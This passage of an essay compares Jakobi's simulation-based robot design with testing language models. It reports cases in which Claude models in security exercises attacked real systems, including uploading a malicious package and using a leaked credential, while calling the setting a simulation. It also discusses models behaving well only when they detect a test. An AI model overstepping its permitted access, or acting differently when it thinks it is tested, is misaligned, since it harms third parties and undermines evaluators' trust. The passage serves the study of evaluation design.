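Jakobi's walking robot had 48 artificial neurons and his maze robot had ten. Each robot did one job, and its network was shaped entirely by one simulator. Before testing, a current language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including text about tests and simulations, so it may recognise that it is being tested. Any cue that it is in a test then acts as an implementation aspect, because a model that behaves well only when the cue is present will pass every test.

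The reverse can also happen. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into other people's systems during security exercises. The models had to get into a target machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake.

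In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the cases in July. At the time the company took the models' statements largely at face value, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming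 from real systems. Editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model thought it was using a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised it wasn't. Stopping may have been luck, because the model carried on in most reruns from earlier points. Anthropic described the common faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals or hiding what they had done.

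A false belief about being in a simulation is therefore only part of the explanation. It does not explain a separate case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, the figures may be a poor guide to what they would do on a real network. Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem because none combined mixed evidence about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had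 no permitted solution. Jakobi's method can fail in the same way if the designers do not think to vary a feature that matters.

His remedy carries over less well to security exercises. A Khepera should avoid walls in simulation and in reality, so its controller should behave the same in both. In a security exercise the difference matters, because the same attack is legitimate against a practice machine and harmful against a stranger's. An attack that transfers perfectly is therefore the worst outcome. A model that ignored every sign of whether its target was real would be safe only if it treated all targets as real, or attacked nothing without clear permission. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.
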